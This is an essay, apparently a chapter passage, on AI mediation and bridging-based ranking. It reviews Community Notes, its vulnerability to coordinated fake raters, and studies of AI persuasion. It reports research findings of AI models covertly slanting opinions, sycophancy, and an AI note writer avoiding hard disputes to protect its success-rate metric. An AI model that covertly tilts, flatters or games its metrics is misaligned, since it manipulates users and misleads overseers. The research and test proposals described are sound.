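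*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where each person has an AI agent that starts from their views and deliberates with other people's agents on their behalf. The aim is to include people who have no time to take part themselves. But this removes the step of the Habermas Machine that most obviously helps in a quarrel, where everyone has to read and respond to a text containing the other side's concerns. Anna's agent could reach a settlement with Ben's while Anna still believed that Ben only wanted to park.

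## Ranking content by approval from both sides

Most people in an online argument won't work out a joint statement, but a platform can still change which of their posts other people see first. Feeds usually favour posts that get many clicks, likes and replies, and an insult can get many of each. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that both sides approve of. In a white paper quoted in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), Aviv Ovadya, an early proponent, described it as rewarding behaviour that leads to "positive interactions across diverse audiences". In a simple example from Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023), a post that both parties like comes first and the most divisive post comes last.

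The best-studied system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears under the post for everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. This is quite different from helping Anna and Ben understand each other, because a note corrects a post rather than explaining what its author meant, and raters never have to talk to an opponent.

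### How the formula finds notes that both sides like

Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, showed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were helpful. Any group that made up 84 per cent of the raters could therefore get a note through by itself. In 2022 the company replaced this rule with a formula that predicts every rating, which Wojcik and colleagues describe:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

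A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall average is μ, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency, since some people rate almost everything as helpful. The product fᵤ × fₙ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's own quality term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint can explain.

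The program works out all these numbers together, choosing the ones that best reproduce the actual ratings, without being told which side anyone is on. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note can appear only if its quality term is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint term is between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass several other checks. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings after the main formula has assessed them.

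Suppose someone in the neighbours' group posts, "If we close the street, ambulances won't get in." Of the 100 residents who rate notes, 80 support the closure and 20 oppose it. Note A reads, "This is scaremongering by people who want to keep their parking." All 80 supporters find it helpful, and none of the 20 opponents do. Note B reads, "Ambulances may enter closed streets", with a link to the town's rules, and 70 per cent of each side find it helpful. For simplicity, let the general average be 0.2, everyone's leniency 0, and the raters' viewpoints +1 for supporters and −1 for opponents.

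For note A, 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ must equal 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ must equal 0 for the smaller, so its quality (iₙ) is 0.3 and its viewpoint (fₙ) is 0.5. For note B, both sums must equal 0.7, so its quality is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger side | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller side | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
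| Total | 80 | 70 |
| Lowest approval on either side | 0% | 70% |
| Quality term | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Quality term with X's penalties | 0.27 | 0.44 |

A plain vote picks A, but the formula shows only B. A simpler bridging rule, which compares only the lowest approval on either side, also picks B. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used both this rule and the Community Notes formula to find statements both groups supported.

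The last row of the table reflects a precaution in X's formula, which penalises large values five times more heavily for quality than for viewpoint. Any support that a shared viewpoint could explain is therefore mostly attributed to viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on quality has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings that put its quality at zero, which real ratings must then outweigh. With equal numbers of raters from each side, a note like B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while one that everybody found helpful would need about nine.

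### Most notes never appear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from 2022 to 2024 and found that only 10 per cent ever got enough approval from both sides to appear. Of those, 30 per cent later disappeared as more ratings came in, which left about 7 in every 100 notes visible. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear. Once a note was visible, people with views similar to its writer's rated it more positively and people with opposing views rated it more negatively, so some of the agreement that had made it visible was lost.

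The main complaint against bridging is that it produces nothing on the matters people argue about most. Meta's version has this gap by design. According to its *Community Notes* page, no note appears where there is too little agreement, and Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes about 6 per cent of proposed notes.

A shortage of ratings, as well as disagreement, keeps notes from being approved. X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54 per cent of the notes still awaiting a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than the ten ratings that approval requires in practice. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes that failed only the quality term in a reconstruction of X's main formula. A third of them had a good enough average rating but too few ratings. Many would never get enough, because raters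 had moved on within a day or so. Platforms could reduce this shortfall by getting more people to rate notes or by requiring fewer ratings.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it on each side is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. When he replayed X's data with this rule, it published 35,945 notes that X had not, and a sample of raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. But the rule would miss about a quarter of the notes that X publishes, and nobody has tried it on a live platform.

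In an argument between two people, a model hasn't necessarily failed if it can't find a restatement that both would accept. It can ask Ben what he meant instead.

### What a visible note changes

Notes that do appear reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues summarise one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Wojcik and colleagues ran surveys with randomly assigned notes and found that people who saw a note were also less likely to agree with the misleading claim. Readers trust notes more than a warning that only says a post is misleading, probably because notes give reasons.

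Notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, by which time people have done most of their sharing. The delay would be worse in an argument, which can turn hostile within one message, as it did when Anna accused Ben of caring about his parking space.

None of this shows that approval from both sides makes a note true. The formula does not measure accuracy, and both sides can make the same mistake. Its defenders can argue that notes which pass tend to be accurate, since 97 per cent were entirely accurate in a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines cited by Miller and colleagues. But raters can check a note about vaccines against good sources. The result is less reassuring for claims about what somebody meant, because the only source is the person who wrote the message.

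Bridging may also change how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the new formula replaced the 84 per cent rule. Afterwards, contributors divided less neatly into two opposing camps, with a score for this division falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Raters seem to have become less partisan but no kinder, although other changes on the platform in those months could have contributed. Ten independent evaluators gave the later notes higher marks on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

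### Raters who coordinate

Because a note's quality term depends on agreement between opponents, someone who wants to cheat needs accounts that look like opponents. In the example above, eight more helpful ratings from genuine supporters of the closure would leave note A's quality term at 0.27, while eight from fake opponents would raise it to just over 0.40. That would be enough for the note, the sneer about parking, to appear under the post.

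*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed how to create such accounts. An organiser has them rate older notes the way a person on the chosen side would, until the formula places them there, and then has them approve the target note. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues found that, among notes with at least ten ratings and a quality term below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent over the threshold. They also found cases in which a "not helpful" rating would raise a note's score, because the formula treated the rating as a sign of the rater's viewpoint.

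Their test covered only the core formula, whereas X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, report that X has since added defences against this attack. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose giving more weight to raters who have judged quality well in the past, which should also reduce the number of ratings needed for a verdict.

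Suppressing a note takes less skill. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already appeared on X, and it lost its helpful status after about a day. The subscribers may not have been responsible, since many notes disappear without any campaign. But the magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

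### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let language models write notes, which raters see labelled as AI-written. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed that people and models both write notes but only people rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts, which wrote only 7.4 per cent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026.

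Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's team was producing 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that appeared. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. On 42 per cent of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one. Some people may have seen the AI's note and decided not to write their own, so the models probably added slightly fewer notes than these figures suggest.

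Raters' politics can affect how much they prefer AI-written notes to human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. It also shrank towards both political extremes, where a mediator would need it most. Still, labelled AI text did at least as well as human text with all three groups, whereas people in other studies devalued AI-written sympathy. People may care less about who wrote a fact-check than about who wrote a sympathetic message.

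X's system also gives AI writers a reason to avoid the hardest disputes. The number of notes a writer can submit each day depends on its success rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. A rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. X's own AI writer predicts which posts are likely to end up with an approved note and skips many of the others. It also deletes notes when their early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it directs the writer towards posts on which the two sides already nearly agree.

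Language models can also combine notes that failed on their own. In *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a model read the unsuccessful notes on a post and wrote 100 merged versions. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicted how a random sample of raters would rate each version. The researchers fed these predictions into the Community Notes formula, removed versions that were biased or speculative, and kept the one with the highest score. The method resembles the simulated election in the Habermas Machine, except that it predicts ratings from people's past behaviour instead of from an opinion they have just written.

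Forty-two people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared the merged notes with the best existing ones and preferred the merged note 75 per cent of the time. But the researchers used only posts where their model had predicted that the merged note would win, so the figure doesn't describe posts in general. The average quality term rose from 0.24 to 0.32, which is still below the threshold, but the penalty may have held it down because each note had only about five ratings.

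A follow-up test is more useful for restating a quarrel. People preferred the draft with the highest predicted score to a randomly chosen draft 61.5 per cent of the time, so selecting among drafts improved on what the model achieved by merging the notes.

### Re-ranking whole feeds

Community Notes affects what appears under a post. Other experiments have changed the order of the posts themselves, often without measuring who approves of them. "Bridging" can also refer to qualities of the text, as Goldberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*. Software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, scores comments for compassion, curiosity, personal stories and reasoned argument. A platform can use such scores immediately, with no history of ratings, but they don't measure whether the other side would like the comment.

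*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that also ranked posts by their content. For ten days, a browser extension showed people on X either fewer or more posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that a change of this size normally takes about three years. However, the margins of error were wide, and the true effect of seeing fewer such posts could be anywhere from close to zero to 4 points.

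*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included a form of ranking by approval. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives together, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. On the study's broader index of hostility, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

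| Ranking | What it did | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant by itself |
| Bridging qualities | Moved up posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant by itself |
| Bridging qualities, less abuse | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
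| Surprising posts | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant by itself |
| Added news | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

The ranking in the first row is the closest to Community Notes, and its result is disappointing but far from conclusive. Each alternative ranking had only about 1,400 participants, too few to reliably detect an effect this small, and all five estimates pointed towards less hostility. Diverse approval also relied on a language model's guesses about what average Democrats and Republicans would value, not their actual ratings. If those guesses were poor, the experiment was a weak test of ranking by approval from both sides. People shown this ranking also spent less time on X, while the other rankings seemed to increase it, so a platform might be reluctant to adopt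 this one.

Stray and colleagues also measured something close to accurate understanding by asking people how much support they thought there was for partisan violence. The new rankings did not measurably improve those estimates or increase empathy for the other side. Participants liked the other party slightly more and their own slightly less, and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

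Comment sections resemble the neighbours' thread more than a feed does. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) found that moving constructive and curious comments up made readers see the discussion as more respectful and trustworthy. Such a ranking could move "So your parking space matters more than children's safety" down the page, where other residents would be less likely to see it. Ben would still get a notification about the message.

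### Scoring restatements for Anna and Ben

A conversation between two people has far too few raters, and nothing to rank except their own messages. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a note rated helpful by one person from each side, with no other ratings, would have a quality term of 0.15. The part of bridging that could help Anna and Ben is the method used for the merged notes, where a model writes several versions and chooses between them by predicting how both camps would react.

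A model could draft four restatements of Ben's question about the clinic and predict what share of each camp would call each one a fair account of his message. The figures below are invented.

| Restatement | Supporters of the closure | Doubters | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben is worried about his parking space." | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| "Ben thinks the closure would abandon people who can't walk far." | 25% | 80% | 25% |
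| "Ben has a question about the closure." | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| "Ben may be open to the closure and is asking how his mother would get to the clinic." | 70% | 75% | 70% |

The score correctly ranks the first two versions low, since each would have made the quarrel worse. But it ranks the third highest, although that version, while true, tells Anna nothing. Ranking by approval from both sides favors texts that contain nothing anyone could dislike, and the easiest way to write one is to leave things out. Community Notes partly avoids this problem because raters judge whether a note is helpful, and an empty note isn't. A tool for restatements could also ask raters whether a draft is helpful, or it could reject any draft that omits a concrete point from the original message. Here, the second rule would remove every version that doesn't mention the clinic, and the fourth would rank highest.

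The predictions would need data. X had collected 127 million ratings by January 2025, but a street has none, so a tool would probably have to use a language model to simulate each camp's reactions, as the diverse-approval ranking did. Chatbots that played typical Democrats and Republicans exaggerated the difference between them, and a tool with the same bias might reject a restatement that both camps would accept.

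The tool could also look for agreement across the wrong divide. X's formula places everyone on a single line that roughly runs from the political left to the right. On Anna's street, the important divide may be between people who can walk to the clinic and people who can't. A restatement could please residents of every political view and still miss Ben's point if nearly all of those residents walk easily.

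Even a perfect prediction would describe each camp as a whole, not Ben in particular, so a sensible tool would use predicted approval only to discard drafts that one side would resent. It would then show Ben the remaining two or three and let him choose one, correct it or reject them all before Anna sees anything.

Researchers could test whether the scoring adds anything to that. In half of a set of real disagreements, they could offer the writer the drafts with the highest predicted approval, and in the other half, drafts chosen at random. They could compare how often writers accept a draft as accurate and how well the other person guesses the writer's views after reading it. If the high-scoring drafts only made the reader feel friendlier, the guesses would be no better than with the random drafts.

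## Experiments in which AI help changed people's opinions

When a model offers Ben three restatements to choose from, its selection may affect what he thinks about the street. In the gun-policy chats, AI suggestions did not change opinions any more than conversation without AI did. But in the British citizens' assembly, support for easier asylum rose by 12 points while a model drafted joint statements. A model's effect on opinions depends partly on its operator's instructions, so experiments with models instructed to persuade people are only indirect evidence of how a mediator would affect them.

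### Models told to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chat about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rate their agreement again. Participants chatted with either a language model or a person trying to persuade them, without being told which. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

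The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points further. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Some of these people probably started near the midpoint and would have crossed it in a second survey anyway, but that was equally true whoever they talked to.

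The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54, which let the models fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had since practised against the AI that beat them, though it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong.

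Limiting the model to human-length responses also lowered people's ratings of how well it understood them, by 6.8 points out of 100. So the version without the limit both changed more minds and left people feeling better understood. Even if Ben reports that a mediator understood him perfectly, it may still have persuaded him to change his opinion.

A mediator would probably influence Ben more by sending him three paragraphs about children's safety than by asking him a single question about the clinic. But a strict word limit also has a drawback, because chatbots answering political questions became more one-sided when they had to be brief. Asking questions avoids both problems, since a question can be short without leaving out anybody's argument.

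### Models with a hidden slant

An AI mediator is more likely to have an undisclosed slant than an instruction to persuade. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) told a model to respond as a liberal, a conservative or a neutral American, and did not tell the participants. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that there were 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans.

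In one task, participants imagined being a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a split, received the model's feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved an average of 8.4 per cent of the budget out of education and welfare, which liberals usually favour. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved 8.4 per cent into those two areas.

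The other task covered obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Here the slanted models shifted opinions more than the neutral one in five of eight comparisons. Fisher and colleagues suspect that opinions in the other three could not shift much further.

The researchers had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget chats. The slanted and neutral models used a similar mix of techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they differed in framing, meaning which aspects of a question they emphasised. A reader watching for pressure would therefore have little to notice.

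Ben's mind would be harder to change about his mother's needs than these participants' minds were about covenant marriage, because he knows more about her needs than any model does. But he may know nothing about how other towns run street closures. If he asks the mediator about that, his opinion would be about as easy to change as theirs were.

### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A model's writing suggestions can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants' posts reflected that side, according to 500 independent judges, and a survey afterwards found that their own attitudes had shifted towards it.

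Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues extended this work to more divisive questions in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while a biased model suggested how to continue. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, calls such suggestions "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and they shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

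That last result matters for any tool that relies on the user to reject bad wording. By the time Ben rejects "I'm open to closing the street", he has already read it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on how people write with an opinionated assistant. A suggestion arrives while the writer is still working out what to say, so it draws their attention and makes some ideas feel more natural to pursue. Writers who then adapt the text to their own tone and experience also adopt its framing. The evidence for this sequence is not strictly causal.

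The gun-policy tool made suggestions only after people had drafted a message, which may be one reason it did not shift their opinions further. Another possible reason is that nobody had prompted the model to favour a side. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same one-sided suggestions to some people before they write and to others after they finish a draft.

### Whether warnings protect people

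Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias in advance and told others about it afterwards. The Transmitter reports that neither helped, and most participants described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, about two-thirds of the people who talked to a slanted model noticed the slant, but the researchers found no sign that noticing it protected them. People who said they knew more than average about AI changed their opinions somewhat less in a few of the comparisons.

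A more pointed warning does more to reduce a model's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that the model's training favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. A vaguer message about bias, which named no party, had less effect.

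Even after the strongest warning, the model kept most of its influence. The warning also made people resist a model that was correcting a mistake, by the standards of academic economics. A warning like this encourages people to trust a source less without helping them tell its good points from its bad ones. If Anna hears that the mediator is biased towards people with cars, she may reject the true statement that Ben never mentioned parking.

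Disclosure afterwards has even less effect once someone has acted. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), 2,012 people chose a book with help from systems that sometimes quietly promoted particular titles. When they learned of the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

The participants who received a partisan warning wrote and argued more, which may be how the warning worked. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes the opposite effect. Tomaino and his colleagues had a model argue with people about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, and told some of them it was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying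 to change it.

This is a problem for a mediator that guesses at what people mean and relies on them to correct its restatements. If Ben thinks arguing with software is useless, he may let a wrong restatement stand. To counter this, the tool could show him, the first time he corrects one, that the text Anna will read has changed.

### Models told only to discuss or inform

Fisher and colleagues' neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support. The topics were obscure, so participants may have had no party line to follow. Still, instructing a model to be neutral evidently does not guarantee a neutral effect. This is consistent with the slant that raters have seen in many current models.

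*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which history summaries by popular chatbots shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the summaries were factually accurate and answered neutral questions. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers attribute the shift to biases from training that affect how a model frames a story.

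*DeliberationBench*, the comparison of AI chats with deliberative polls, is the broadest test of models that had not been told to persuade. Three-quarters of its participants talked to a model about policy proposals and were encouraged to treat it as a discussion partner, while the rest talked to it about travel. About 44 per cent of the first group said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers on American political questions changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Part of that change is noise, but their opinions also moved significantly compared with those of the travel group. The shifts were modest next to those that models produce when told to persuade.

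All six models influenced users by similar amounts, even though users rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. A platform that monitors its AI mediator only through user ratings could therefore miss how much it influences their opinions.

### Whether a good direction makes influence acceptable

After a chat with a model, opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. This pattern did not appear in the travel group, so simply using a chatbot does not explain it.

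This can be seen as reassuring because people who disagree about tax may still agree that a balanced discussion among citizens is a fair way to change one's mind, though they will not agree on which way a model should move opinions. If a model moves opinions as such a discussion would, that is some evidence against the fear that the model's own bias caused the change.

The comparison has gaps, several of which the researchers point out. People can move in the same direction for different reasons, so a matching result does not show that they weighed the arguments. A model could also give people better information than the poll did, yet look worse because its results differ from the poll's. About half of the proposals concerned AI chatbots, which gives the chatbot a conflict of interest. The researchers are especially worried by any departure from the polls that benefits a model's maker.

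Unlike the polls, the chats did not bring opinions closer together. If anything, opinions became slightly more varied, though not clearly more than in the travel group. The researchers suspect sycophancy, meaning that models tell users what they want to hear more than a human opponent would, but they did not test this explanation.

The bigger difficulty for a mediator is that the benchmark concerns what is good for a public, whereas Anna and Ben each need fair treatment in their own dispute. Suppose a deliberative poll found that informed residents tend to come to support street closures. A mediator that nudged Ben towards supporting the closure would match the poll but would still be favouring Anna. It would be different if Ben changed his mind because Anna told him that residents who cannot walk far could still be driven to their doors. He could check that claim, and he would know who had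 made it and why.

### Why the influence may be smaller in everyday life

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models are persuasive but doubts that this will matter as much as some people fear. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Most of the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues, and even there Simon reports an average shift of around 10 points out of 100.

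He also cites an estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is fairly small because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that current models probably do not out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but that it is surprisingly difficult to know. The lack of evidence could mean that the effects are small or that nobody has measured them. Campaigns reportedly do use AI to text with voters.

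The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These arguments are convincing for election campaigns but much less so for a mediator. Anna and Ben are already reading the thread and waiting for the next message, so the mediator has their attention. Anna may have a settled view on the closure, but neither she nor Ben has decided whether an exception should cover taxis or which hours the closure should apply. And if the residents vote that evening, the mediator's influence could affect the vote even if it would have worn off by spring.

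### Four ways to tilt the neighbours' argument

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A mediator can do something in between. Every sentence in the table below is consistent with what Anna and Ben wrote, but each column helps one of them. In the last row, the person who calls in the mediator has asked for help with their own aim.

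| The mediator's choice | Tilted towards Anna | Tilted towards Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Which points it restates | "Anna wants the children to be able to play outside. Ben has a question about access." | "Ben wants to know how his mother would get to the clinic. Anna has a proposal about traffic." |
| Whose anger it softens | "Anna is concerned about children's safety. Ben answered her with 'Typical.'" | "Ben clarified that he hadn't mentioned parking. Anna had accused him of putting it before children's safety." |
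| Which compromise it names first | "You could close the street and make an exception for residents who can't walk far. Or you could close it only on Sundays." | "You could close the street only on Sundays. Or you could close it every day, with an exception for residents who can't walk far." |
| Whether it favours the person who called it in | "Anna, to get the closure agreed, you'll need an answer to Ben's question." | "Ben, to protect your mother's trips, you could ask for a condition before you agree to anything." |

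The first choice is the framing Fisher and colleagues found in their slanted models. "A question about access" is true, but it makes a woman's need to see a doctor sound like an administrative detail. Anna could read it without realizing that anyone's health was involved.

The second choice matters because people adjust their judgements of emotion to match an AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Labels for people can have a similar influence without any AI. In *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, people read invented news reports about alleged wrongdoing, and the experiments suggest that calling someone the victim affects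 readers' attitudes to the case. A mediator that describes Anna as "concerned" and quotes Ben's rudest word in effect tells the street that Ben started the argument.

The order of compromises probably matters because people tend to discuss the first concrete offer and treat later ones as changes to it. In the left-hand version, the neighbours would start from a daily closure and argue about exceptions. In the right-hand version, they would start from a Sunday closure and argue about adding days. The mediator has not recommended anything in either version.

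A mediator's approach can also influence people who are only reading the argument. Govers and colleagues showed readers polarised online debates with an AI mediator added. Readers were about three times as likely to become less polarised in their own opinions when the mediator was accommodating, meaning highly cooperative and not pressing a position, as when there was no mediator. A compromising mediator did poorly on that measure, although it made readers more likely to think that the debaters could reach a consensus. The debaters were not taking part live, so the study is evidence about onlookers and not about people in an argument, like Anna and Ben.

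The fourth choice is the hardest to avoid, because language models are meant to help the user. If Anna opens the chatbot and asks it to sort things out, it reads her account first, and its task is to do what she wants. The sycophancy suspected in DeliberationBench would then favour only her. A mediator that both people had to invite, and that heard from each of them before writing anything, would at least not start out as one person's assistant.

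Any one of these choices may have little effect, but a model with a consistent bias will tend to make all of them in the same direction, in every dispute where people use it.

### Checks against a tilt

Four checks could reveal or limit such a tilt, and researchers have tried them to very different extents.

| Check | What it is good at catching | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
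| Swap the two sides and compare the model's messages | Unequal treatment of the same behaviour | In Anthropic's paired requests, but with a single user and no quarrel |
| Compare changes of opinion with those in conversations without the mediator | A push in one direction, whatever its cause | In the gun-policy chats and, with chats about travel as the comparison, in DeliberationBench |
| Let each person approve the restatement of their own view | Points that the model has left out or added | Not tested as a protection in any of these experiments |
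| Keep the original messages visible | Missing details and softened anger | Not tested as a protection in any of these experiments |

A tester can extend the paired test on the neighbours' exchange by swapping the sides, without needing participants. Besides reversing the proposal, the tester can swap who makes the accusation, which compromise comes first and who asks for help, changing one at a time to see which affects the output. This shows whether the model's messages are uneven, but not whether the unevenness affects anybody.

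For that, researchers need real disagreements and a comparison group. They could randomly decide whether a supporter or an opponent of the closure calls the mediator in, and leave other pairs without one. Let *s* be the average shift towards the closure when the supporter calls, and *o* the shift when the opponent calls, each after subtracting the shift in pairs without a mediator. Two kinds of lean then separate:

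lean towards the closure = (s + o) ÷ 2

lean towards the caller = (s − o) ÷ 2

Suppose that, on a 7-point scale, *s* is 0.6 and *o* is 0.2. The mediator then moves people 0.4 points towards the closure, whoever calls the mediator in, and a further 0.2 points towards whatever the caller wants. Nobody could detect a lean of 0.4 points from a single quarrel. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers would need about 100 mediated and 100 unmediated pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

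A fair mediator could still produce a lean towards the closure if the supporters had a better case and the mediator helped both sides see it. Researchers would therefore also have to look at the messages and ask whether people who changed their minds can give a reason that came from their neighbour or from a fact they could check. A better case could not explain a lean towards the caller, because the quality of the arguments does not depend on who opened the chatbot.

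Letting Anna and Ben approve descriptions of their own views and see each other's original messages could help them during the conversation, even if the model had never been tested. The closest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, where people preferred group statements that took account of their critiques. But they were judging a joint text rather than a description of their own view, and they did not see one another's original opinions. In the gun-policy chats, the sender approved the restatement, rather than the person whose view it described.

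The writing-assistant experiments also point to a weakness in relying on approval. If a suggestion can shift the opinions of people who reject it, it can presumably shift the opinions of people deciding whether to approve it. This is another reason to ask Ben a question before showing him any wording, and then to put his answer beside the model's version.

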